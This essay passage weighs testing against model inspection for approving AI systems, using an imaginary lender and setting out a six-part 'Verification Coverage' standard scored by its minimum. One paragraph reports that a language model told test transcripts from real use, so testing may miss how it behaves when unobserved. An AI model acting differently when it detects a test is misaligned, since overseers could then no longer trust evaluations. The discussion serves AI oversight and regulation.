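A tester who can run a model on any input still needs the right inputs and the right answers for them. Suppose again that one applicant in 5,000 is of some unusual kind. To be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 1% of such applicants, the tester needs to see it handle about 300 of them without an error. She would have to draw about 1.5 million applications at random to find that many.

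If she knew which kind of applicant to worry about, she could look for 300 of them directly. But Chu and colleagues warn that test sets usually don't identify such groups.

Reading a model can suggest where to look for problems. Shen accepts this and says that interpretability can produce certificates from little or no data and is particularly good at revealing a model's limitations. Interpretability can also help people whose contract is still vague, because they may recognise from a model's rules that the model is unfair before they can say precisely what fairness requires.

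Testing is weakest for claims about every possible input. In the lender's linear score, the minus sign on missed payments proves that more missed payments always lower the score if the other inputs stay the same. No number of test cases could prove this for an unreadable model with continuous inputs. Shen would count the proof from the minus sign as a behavior certificate, so the disagreement is smaller than the slogan suggests. Shen objects to valuing readability for its own sake rather than for what it lets people conclude about behaviour, and I think that objection is right.

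Neither method works for some contracts. A lender that has never lent to self-employed people has no records of their repayment to test the model against, and reading the formula won't make up for the missing records.

Language models create a further difficulty for Shen's argument, which relies on a model giving the same output whenever it gets the same input. A test is rarely identical to real use. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Someone could run such a model as often as she likes and still not see how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

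### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues conclude that neither inspection nor test scores should be the sole basis for deciding whether an organisation may use a model. They want authorities to approve particular uses of a model, not the model in general, because a model's abilities can differ sharply between similar tasks. In one field experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on a task beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those who didn't.

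They propose a standard called Verification Coverage, which has six components. The last column shows what the imaginary lender might offer for each.

| Component | Question | Lender's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use is within the approved purpose? | 97% of applications come from salaried people, the approved group |
| Verifier strength | Can anyone check the outputs? | Repayment records and staff reviews of refusals |
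| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone notice if performance fell? | A statistical plan for tracking defaults |
| Accountability clarity | Who is responsible? | A named executive |
| Contestability | Can applicants get reasons and appeal? | An appeals process with recorded response times and outcomes |
| Revocation readiness | What would make the lender stop, and who decides? | A default rate that triggers suspension, and a named decision-maker |

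Each component gets a 1 if it is present and well documented, and a 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

Verification Coverage = min(v1, v2, v3, v4, v5, v6)

If the lender has everything except a monitoring plan, its average is 0.83 but its result is 0, so it doesn't get approval. An average would let a good appeals process make up for a failure to notice that the model had stopped working. A result of 1 doesn't guarantee approval, because the authority still has to judge the remaining risks.

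Konrad and colleagues use the components to compare how different fields regulate AI. Medicine is strong on approving specific uses but weak on monitoring. In a review they cite of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, only 62 had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release. American credit law does well on giving people reasons and a way to appeal, but the public usually can't see whether a lender's model is getting worse.

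Because the scores are yes-or-no, the authority has to make some hard decisions, such as whether it is enough for 97% of applications to fall within the approved purpose, or whether 80% would do. None of the six components measures accuracy, so a model that is often wrong could score 1 on all of them. Konrad and colleagues intend the standard to be used alongside test scores. A good score could also hide gaps in monitoring. For example, a lender can track defaults among its borrowers, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

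No component requires anyone to look inside the model. Inspection is one of four sources of evidence, alongside tests of behaviour, independent review, and advice from experts and the people affected. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspection may be the most direct way to detect a hidden goal. But finding a problem inside a model doesn't mean anyone can correct it. They cite a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between detecting hazards in a model's internal activity and the model acting on them in its output.

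Some people compare approving a model to licensing a surgeon, which doesn't require a theory of how the surgeon thinks. Hospitals rely on training, supervision, monitoring and the power to withdraw the licence. The comparison is partly fair, but a fault in a model can affect far more people than a surgeon's bad habit, because every copy of the model shares it. Monitoring may detect the fault only after it has harmed many people, so finding faults beforehand matters more for models than for surgeons.

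Tests measure how often the model is right about people like the lender's past customers. Input limits can send self-employed applicants to a loan officer, and monitoring can reveal that salaried customers have started to default more often. Reading the models can show where to direct these checks. Comparing the lender's tree with its GAM, for instance, revealed a group of low-income applicants for whom the two models give very different predictions. The lender could check how similar customers repaid before automating decisions about this group, or have an officer decide each case.
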